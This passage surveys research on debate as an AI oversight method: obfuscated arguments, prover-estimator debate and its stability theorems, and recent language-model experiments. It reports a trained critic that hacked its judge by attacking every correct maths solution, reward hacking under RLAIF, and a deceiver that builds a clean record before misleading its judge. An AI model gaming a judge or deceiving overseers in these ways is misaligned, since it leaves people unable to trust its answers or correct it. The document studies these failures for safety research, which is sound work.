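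Those debates also left out experiments. Someone could float a block of ice containing an air bubble in a tub and see whether the water spills, which would settle the question without anyone finding the flawed step. Experiments are less useful for questions about a plan's long-term effects, where the result may arrive long after training ends.

Barnes and Christiano may also have been asking too much of debate. They wanted a method that would reveal everything a model knows, which is difficult even with a cooperative person, because much of what people know is hard to put into words. Reliable access to part of what a model knows would still be valuable, especially if it was enough to detect catastrophic plans. However, developers would have to know which answers they could rely on, and a successful obfuscated argument would make a false answer look reliable.

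In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, Shah (2021) was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice. Shah suspected that existing techniques for making AI systems robust could deal with it, but was confused about how the two fit together and wanted to see more work.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step. But they worried that an expert's only reason for calling an argument obfuscated might be a feeling, developed by working on many physics problems, that the approach is messy, and debate handles that kind of knowledge badly.

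*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the prime number example, Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen, then asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If she says no when there is one, he can show the factor and win. If she admits she doesn't know, she has no basis for her confident claims about RSA-2048.

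This works only if Bob can create a question whose hidden answer he knows, and Alice can't tell that question from a real one. Some problems don't allow this, such as a puzzle that asks for an input that a scrambling function turns into a string of zeros. Bob can't create one with a known solution without solving it himself. If the puzzle allowed any target string, he could pick an input, scramble it, and use the result as the target.

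In the comments on the post, a reader objected that the copy of Alice could say "I don't know" to every question. A reply conceded that this would count against Alice only if the new questions were about as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to state that condition usefully.

Another, more hopeful comment was that an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may be hard in most subjects. If researchers could identify the subjects where it is possible, they could avoid them. One reply was that milder versions are probably common, such as when a task asks for the best option and more work would turn up a better one. In those cases, Bob can usually win by working longer. The prime number case is harder because his search yields nothing until he finds a factor.

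### Tests with language models

The problem was still open in 2025. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. Part of their case is that the training gives nearly the same results as a procedure it is meant to speed up. They call obfuscated arguments the "primary failure mode" for this part, because expanding the whole debate would expose the flaw but the debaters can't feasibly do so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes avoiding the problem as an area of active research. Prover-estimator debate avoids it for stable arguments, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when the arguments are unstable.

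No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often language models win with obfuscated arguments. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a closely related experiment, which trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The training failed. With the smallest model, the accuracy of the debater that estimates probabilities stayed around 60%, and the other debater's rewards were mostly negative. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support.

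Guan and Hou say that they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. Their debates were also too shallow for the problem to arise in its usual form. The experiment shows how hard these small models were to train, but not whether better debaters could hide or find flaws.

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026) tested whether a few checks help a judge. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions about fictional countries. Both could read a page-long description, but the judge could only ask another model whether the text supported particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

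| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. In debates that the larger judge got right without checks but wrong with them, about 60% of the errors arose because the checking model wrongly rejected something the honest debater had said. With the smaller judge, about 80% arose because it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's case. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. The honest debater could look up every fact, so the flaws were not hidden from both sides, and these errors came from using the checks badly.

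*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes a more closely related problem. One model proposed solutions to competition maths problems, and another criticised them before a judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or incorrect. In a version with an extra round, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then argue against it in the final turn. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, although the solutions kept getting more accurate.

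This resembles the dishonest Bob who insists that a correct argument contains a mistake. But the judge's weakness explains much of the result, because a stronger judge was slower to give in and these solutions were short enough to check in full. The published curves also come from a single random starting point.

Other training results are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a single model trained on a judge's rewards first became more accurate at maths and then less accurate, even as its rewards kept rising. Training by debate reduced this effect. Again, the tasks did not include long arguments with flaws that neither debater could find.

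### Blurring an opponent's argument

Economists use the word "obfuscation" to mean something different. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, model an accuser and a respondent who compete for public support. The accuser moves first, and both commit to a way of informing the public before they learn the state.

In one version, the respondent can only add to what the accuser reveals. In the other, the respondent can only blur it, and the public sees only the blurred message. Blurring stands for what Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk call toxic arguments, such as scandalous claims or personal attacks that make people discount what the other side said.

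When one side's gain is the other's loss, there is an equilibrium in which the public learns the state if the respondent can only add information, and one in which the public learns nothing if the respondent can only blur it. Under some further assumptions about preferences, these are the only equilibria. The results don't depend on which side the public favours at the start.

This happens because either side can enforce the result alone. If the respondent can only add information, either side can reveal the state. If the respondent can only blur information, the accuser can keep the public from learning anything by revealing nothing, and the respondent can do the same by blurring everything. Any other outcome that one side prefers is worse for the other side, which can prevent it.

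The same reasoning applies to the climate bill in Ravindran and Cui's example, which passed only 60% of the time because the corporate lobbyist could reveal the truth. If the environmental lobbyist could blur the corporate report, the politician would learn nothing and the bill would always pass.

In this model, obfuscation destroys information that one side could have given the public, and banning it is enough to reveal the truth when the two sides have opposed interests. The critic in the maths experiment did something similar to obfuscation by making the judge disregard correct solutions.

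In an obfuscated argument, neither debater has ever known where the flaw is. Alice doesn't need to obscure anything Bob says about RSA-2048, because he couldn't name a factor even under a rule that kept every word of his case intact.

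## Stability: arguments that survive errors in their parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. It quantifies Barnes and Christiano's idea of a robust argument and bases the rewards on it. Alice (the prover) still divides claims into subclaims, but Bob (the estimator) assigns them probabilities instead of looking for the flaw.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a corrected version of their June 2025 preprint that fixes an error in the main theorem and changes the definition of stability. Anything written about the protocol in 2025 therefore describes different guarantees from the corrected version. This includes Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary in *Prover-Estimator Debate* and the discussion beneath it.

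### A debate with one division

Suppose Alice says that most of the 12 published papers on a subject support a statistical assumption. She is right, because 8 of them do. The judge has time to read one paper. The designers have set ρ, the number that measures robustness, to 4. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers yes, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The system draws a yes or a no at random with that probability. Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
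2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into 12 subclaims, one for each paper.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible pattern of true and false subclaims. The system draws one pattern, and the combining rule (here, a majority vote) turns it into a yes or a no for the whole claim. The system compares this outcome with Bob's estimate from step 1, to check whether he is consistent.
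4. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's overall probability for that subclaim is now the estimate in dispute. In a deeper tree, steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. At a leaf, Alice again says which way Bob is wrong, and the judge settles the matter. The system gets whatever the judge needs to read from a copy of Alice that sees none of the debate, so all her leaves have to come from one fixed argument.

In steps 3 and 5, Alice's reward is

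scale × direction × (outcome − Bob's estimate).

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The scale grows by a factor of ρ each round and ends at 1, so in a tree of depth d the reward in step 1 is multiplied by 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. With one division and ρ = 4, the three scales are 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

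The table shows what an honest Alice earns on average against three versions of Bob.

| Bob's estimates | First draw | Consistency check | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 0% for the claim, then accurate | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0% for the claim, then consistent with that | 0 | 0 | At least 1/4 | At least 1/4 |

In the last row, Bob must make the majority fail in every draw, so at least two of the eight supporting papers have to come out as unsupportive each time. This means his probabilities for those eight papers average at most 75%. Alice picks one that he rates at 75% or less and says "too low". The judge reads the paper and finds that it supports the assumption, so Alice gains at least 1/4, and Bob loses least by being accurate from the start.

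### What ρ measures

The reason for setting ρ to 4 is that this is how much the majority vote can magnify Bob's errors. In general:

> A division of a claim into subclaims is **ρ-stable** if, whenever the probability of error on each subclaim is at most ε, the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε.

The errors may be related in any way, so ρ describes the worst case. Suppose a claim is true exactly when all q of its subclaims are true, and that they are all true. Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false with probability qε, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then off by only ε on each subclaim, but by qε on the claim. The probability that at least one subclaim is false is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so his error on the claim can't exceed qε, and ρ = q.

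For the 12 papers, the error probabilities on the eight supporting papers add up to at most 8ε. Overturning the majority takes at least two simultaneous errors, so its probability is at most 8ε/2 = 4ε. Bob can reach this limit by spreading his errors evenly over pairs of papers, which gives ρ = 4. ρ stays close to 4 whenever there are many subclaims and two thirds are true, because about a quarter of the true ones must fail to overturn the majority. If only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single failure is enough, and ρ = 50.

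A "no" answer can be much more stable than a "yes". Suppose again that a claim requires all its subclaims to be true, but now one of them is false. The claim will look true only if Bob is wrong about that particular subclaim, so ρ = 1 however many others there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that ρ-stability is the same thing as a limit on *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. A sensitive block B is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them were reversed together, would change the conclusion. Give each such block a weight w<sub>B</sub> ≥ 0. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight,

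max Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, where the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1.

The weight on each set B, multiplied by ε, can be read as the probability that Bob is wrong about exactly the subclaims in B. The constraint then means that he is wrong about each subclaim with probability at most ε, and the scaled weights sum to the probability that he reaches a wrong conclusion.

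We can also get the same number by putting weights on the subclaims instead. Every sensitive block must contain a total weight of at least 1, and we make the overall weight as small as possible. Giving each of the eight supporting papers a weight of 1/2 meets the requirement for every block, since any two of them together weigh 1, and the overall weight is again 4.

The 2025 preprint instead measured Bob's errors using *conditional* probabilities, meaning the probability that a subclaim is true given the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. Suppose a majority of three subclaims decides a claim and all three are true. If each of Bob's conditional probabilities is at least 90%, the majority comes out false at most 2.8% of the time.

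The July 2026 version uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning Bob's overall probability for each subclaim. Bob might say that each of the three pairs of subclaims has a 5% chance of being the false pair, and that otherwise all three subclaims are true. Each subclaim then has a 10% chance of being false, but the majority has a 15% chance of being false, so ρ = 1.5.

The preprint's theorem assumed ρ = 1/2, so that errors would shrink on the way up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrated this with an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should give about 95% confidence in the main claim. Under the corrected definition, errors can at best be kept from growing. If any set of errors would change the conclusion, Bob can say that they all happen together with probability ε, so ρ can't be below 1.

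### Why an honest Alice earns something

By the *completeness* theorem, Alice can earn at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average if the argument tree is ρ-stable throughout and she can answer every question in it. This holds whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The proof tracks Bob's error down the tree. Suppose his estimate for the current claim is off by e. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply a more accurate estimate for that claim, the consistency check rewards Alice for the difference. If they don't, stability means he is off by at least e/ρ on some subclaim. Alice picks the subclaim where he is furthest off and takes the dispute into the next round, where rewards are ρ times as large. Bob can reduce his error by at most a factor of ρ per round, and the increase in rewards exactly offsets that reduction.

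Adding up the rounds, if Bob's opening estimate is off by e, an honest Alice earns at least

1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + e × (1/ρ<sup>d</sup> − 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>).

With the 12 papers and an opening error of 1, this comes to 1/16 + (1/4 − 1/16) = 1/4, as in the table.

Alice needs the right answers throughout the argument to locate Bob's largest error. This requirement is the provability condition mentioned earlier, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *𝒜-provability*, where 𝒜 is the set of strategies available to her. They allow provability and stability each to fail on a small fraction γ of questions, so the guarantee covers all but a fraction 2γ.

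In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving explained why stability would mean little without this condition. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem as algebra over a finite number system in a way that always produces plenty of independent evidence, and therefore a stable argument. But Alice might be unable to work out the answers to the new questions.

### Why a dishonest Alice earns almost nothing

The earlier safe example shows how Bob can defend himself against a flaw he can't find. Both debaters know that some 12-digit number opens the safe, but neither knows which one. Alice claims that none of them does.

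Bob gives Alice's claim a probability of 0%. Alice divides it into a claim about the lower half of the range and a claim about the upper half. Bob replies that exactly one of the two is false, and that each has a 50% chance of being the false one. Every draw then makes the whole claim false, which agrees with his opening estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She then picks a half and has to say whether 50% is too high or too low. She doesn't know which, so on average she gains nothing by guessing.

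The same thing happens in each later round. At the end, Bob says that the one remaining number has roughly a one in a trillion chance of opening the safe, and Alice has no better estimate. Under these rules, Bob gives a good answer when he admits that each step is only very probably right, although the same admission used to make him lose the debate.

The *soundness* theorem generalises this. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob, not too much larger, who keeps her average reward below

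(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

where a smaller η takes more computation. Bob does this by giving probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth. To show that such probabilities exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with equal probabilities for every pattern of answers. Whenever Alice could profit from some regularity in Bob's errors, they adjust the probabilities to remove it. A standard result about this kind of adjustment, called online gradient descent, limits how many corrections Bob needs.

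Nobody could train Bob with this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him.

The proof also lets Bob consult Alice's strategy as often as his budget allows. A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, with Bob able to see Alice's reasoning or at least her context. If Alice were a much stronger or very different model, she could probably steer through an argument in ways Bob could not defend against.

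Together, the two theorems imply that lying lowers Alice's reward. If stable, provable arguments exist for all the questions, Alice can earn at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> by being honest. Any strategy that earns her as much against Bob's best response can therefore be wrong on at most a fraction η × ρ<sup>d+1</sup> of the questions. This result describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she always faces something close to his best response.

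The guarantee is about averages. Alice may still do well on a particular question that she gets wrong.

### Correct arguments that the protocol can't reward

Soundness doesn't require stability, and this asymmetry is the protocol's main attraction for safety. Developers can use the protocol without knowing whether stable arguments exist. If none exist, Alice's average reward stays low, and as long as Bob is playing well, developers can see from the rewards that training has not worked.

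But some correct arguments also earn almost nothing. Suppose an honest Alice has a proof with 1,000 steps, all of them correct and all of them important. If she presents them in a single division, the true ρ is 1,000, but the designers have set it to 4. Bob says that her conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, equally likely to be any of them. He is wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1% on each step. Alice loses the opening draw, the consistency check finds nothing, and whichever step she sends to the judge earns her 0.001. A stable argument would have guaranteed her 1/16.

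A dishonest Alice with one wrong step that she can't locate would earn zero on average against the same Bob. The difference of 0.001 between the two Alices' average earnings is the chance of finding the wrong step by checking one at random. Bob's answers are the same in both debates, and neither Alice can make them look different.

Setting ρ to 1,000 would make the honest argument acceptable, but then the opening reward would be one millionth. Dividing the argument more gradually also leaves the reward tiny. If the safe couldn't be opened, an honest Alice could say so and halve the range 40 times with ρ = 2, but her guaranteed reward would be about one part in two trillion.

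Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction as natural when people have to make fuzzy judgements. Scientists who combine many studies routinely drop each study in turn to see whether the overall result changes, and they distrust a result that depends on a single study. The restriction seems reasonable for evidence about a drug, but much less so for a mathematical proof or a computer program, which is still worth having when correct even though one wrong step can ruin it.

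### What the guarantee costs

The larger the gap between what an honest Alice earns and what a dishonest one earns, the easier it is to tell them apart in training. This gap depends on the argument, as two trees of similar size show.

| | Halving tree | Majority tree |
|---|---|---|
| Subclaims per claim (q) | 2 | 12, of which 8 are true |
| Depth (d) | 10 | 3 |
| Leaves | 1,024 | 1,728 |
| ρ | 2 | 4 |
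| Honest Alice's guaranteed reward | 1/2,048 | 1/256 |
| 2<sup>3q</sup> | 64 | About 69 billion |

In the halving tree for the 1,024 invoices, the gap is of the same order as Bob's 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single wrong invoice by picking halves at random, so the estimates and growing rewards gain nothing over random search. The majority tree does better, with a gap nearly seven times as large as the 1 in 1,728 chance of hitting one particular leaf.

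The trouble with wide majorities is on Bob's side. The corrected bound on his computation is proportional to

q × 2<sup>3q</sup> × n × d<sup>2</sup> / η<sup>2</sup>,

where n is the length of the question. For 99 papers, the factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> alone is about 10<sup>89</sup>.

The value of η must also be smaller than the gap, or Alice could offset her lies with the slack η allows her. So 1/η<sup>2</sup> must be larger than ρ<sup>2(d+1)</sup>, which is about 4.2 million for the halving tree. Multiplying by 64 gives a lower bound of about 270 million, yet the tree has only 1,024 leaves, which Bob could check one by one. The corresponding figure for the majority tree is about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, for a tree with 1,728 leaves.

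These are upper limits, and a cleverly trained Bob might need far less. The theorem is about growth as trees get deeper with q fixed. Even then, the bound grows like ρ<sup>2d</sup> while the number of leaves grows like q<sup>d</sup>, so it guarantees a saving only when ρ is less than the square root of q. The majority tree in the table does not meet this condition, since 4<sup>2</sup> is more than 12. A majority of three subclaims that are all true meets it, with ρ = 1.5 and a manageable 2<sup>9</sup> = 512, but the saving appears only in trees dozens of levels deep.

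### Sampling instead of estimating

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice divides the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then computes the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. If it is above the agreed ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights described above, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

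With the 12 papers, he would pick uniformly at random from the eight that Alice says support the claim, as in the earlier example of 99 papers. If her claim is false, he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and catches her with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so one loss exposes a false claim. In the majority tree, each debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. The halving tree needs about 3,070 debates to reach 95%, the same as the number of checks needed when picking invoices at random.

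This Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on its parts. He doesn't need to know whether any of Alice's answers is right, how likely it is to be right, or the probability of each of 2<sup>q</sup> patterns. The guarantee holds on every individual question. This game has an explicit rule for rejecting delicate arguments, whereas in prover-estimator debate their rejection is a side effect of the rewards.

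The lower bound that applied earlier to the invoices also applies to these trees. If every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ, someone has to ask a number of questions proportional to ρ<sup>d</sup>. Li and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Bob might exploit his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or a protocol might use some structure in human judgement. The second approach has worked very well in complexity theory, where the verifier can examine the code of the computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code of a human judgement, though some weaker kind of access might help.

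Developers may not need a second debater if the computation is fixed and robust enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) constructs protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a verifier. According to Li and colleagues, one version works when corrupting a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result, which is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. This version needs the whole computation laid out at the start, while a debate can build its tree as it goes.

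### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Barnes, who with Christiano had described the problem, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she also called the paper's title, with its claim of avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

She saw two reasons for hope. The first is that the problem may rarely come up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because most of what debaters know is supported by a compact and stable argument. The debaters in her experiments might have found such arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is that a protocol might be able to distinguish cases where the debaters would have known where to look for a flaw if there had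 been one. Such a protocol could accept some long and delicate arguments, but prover-estimator debate does not try to make this distinction.

Irving agreed with her. He hoped to run more debates with human participants and build data sets that probe obfuscation, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Barnes wanted fewer, deeper experiments with well-trained judges, to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

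Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the safety case for debate, asked Barnes why she was not more persuaded. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case the paper should still be news to most people, or that she might think the theorem's Bob needed too much computation to matter. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, since anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She said it was hard to tell honest arguments of that kind from dishonest ones, and that the new protocol did not solve the examples in her original post.

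The later results support Barnes. For a halving tree, the corrected theorem gives no improvement over random search, and the lower bound shows that this is not just a weakness in the proof. In 2025 she remarked that the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. That was true of the old condition. The new one allows such arguments but sets ρ = q for them at every division, which in a large tree has nearly the same effect as ruling them out.

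Still, Pfau had a point about soundness. Before this protocol, a developer who wanted to ignore obfuscated arguments had to find a way to recognise them. Prover-estimator debate automatically withholds the reward for them, even when the judge doesn't know anything is wrong. How useful this is depends on how often important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows.

Pfau suggested one way to start finding out. The debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a certain other theorem, and only they can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau found it unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a case.

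### When agreement is worth something

In the preprint, stability came from independent evidence. If people can support each basic judgement with enough independent evidence, Alice can replace that judgement with a majority vote, a method of correcting errors that goes back to John von Neumann. The corrected definition no longer assumes that Bob's errors are independent, but independence still matters for the combining rule.

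Stability guarantees that small errors about the 12 papers will not change the vote much. The vote may still be a poor guide to whether the assumption holds if the papers share a faulty data set. Someone must already have judged that a majority of such papers settles the matter.

The research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem that an AI system could make people too confident by supplying many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* proposes a partial defence of examining many past debates with the same prover to estimate how often its pieces of evidence fail together. The judge would then refuse to rely on votes where that figure is too high. But this requires a long record, and a patient deceiver could behave well until it had built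 one and then mislead the judge.

### The protocol in training

Guan and Hou's failed attempt to train small Llama models is the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They argue that ordinary training may be unable to reach the equilibrium the theory describes, and that scale alone does not explain the failure.

Some measurements suggest that very little learning took place. Alice's behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model, so replacing her with an untrained copy would probably have made little difference. In a sample debate after training, Bob's estimates stayed near 50% at every level, although he could see the whole passage.

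But the set-up departed from the theory in ways that make the result hard to interpret. Guan and Hou trained Bob directly to match noisy labels that larger models gave to the subclaims, instead of having him play the zero-sum game. Nothing in the training rewarded Alice for dividing claims sensibly, so the combining rule was often applied to poorly chosen subclaims. Neither stability nor 𝒜-provability is likely to have held, and without them the completeness theorem gives Alice no guarantee. Computing power was also limited, though it is unclear how much this affected the result. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

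Guan and Hou don't regard their result as a refutation. They recommend starting with leaf claims that a program can check exactly, collecting a set of coherent divisions, and training Bob on those until his probabilities are reliable. They would train the two debaters together only after that, updating Bob many times for each update to Alice, and then test them on deep arguments with hidden flaws.
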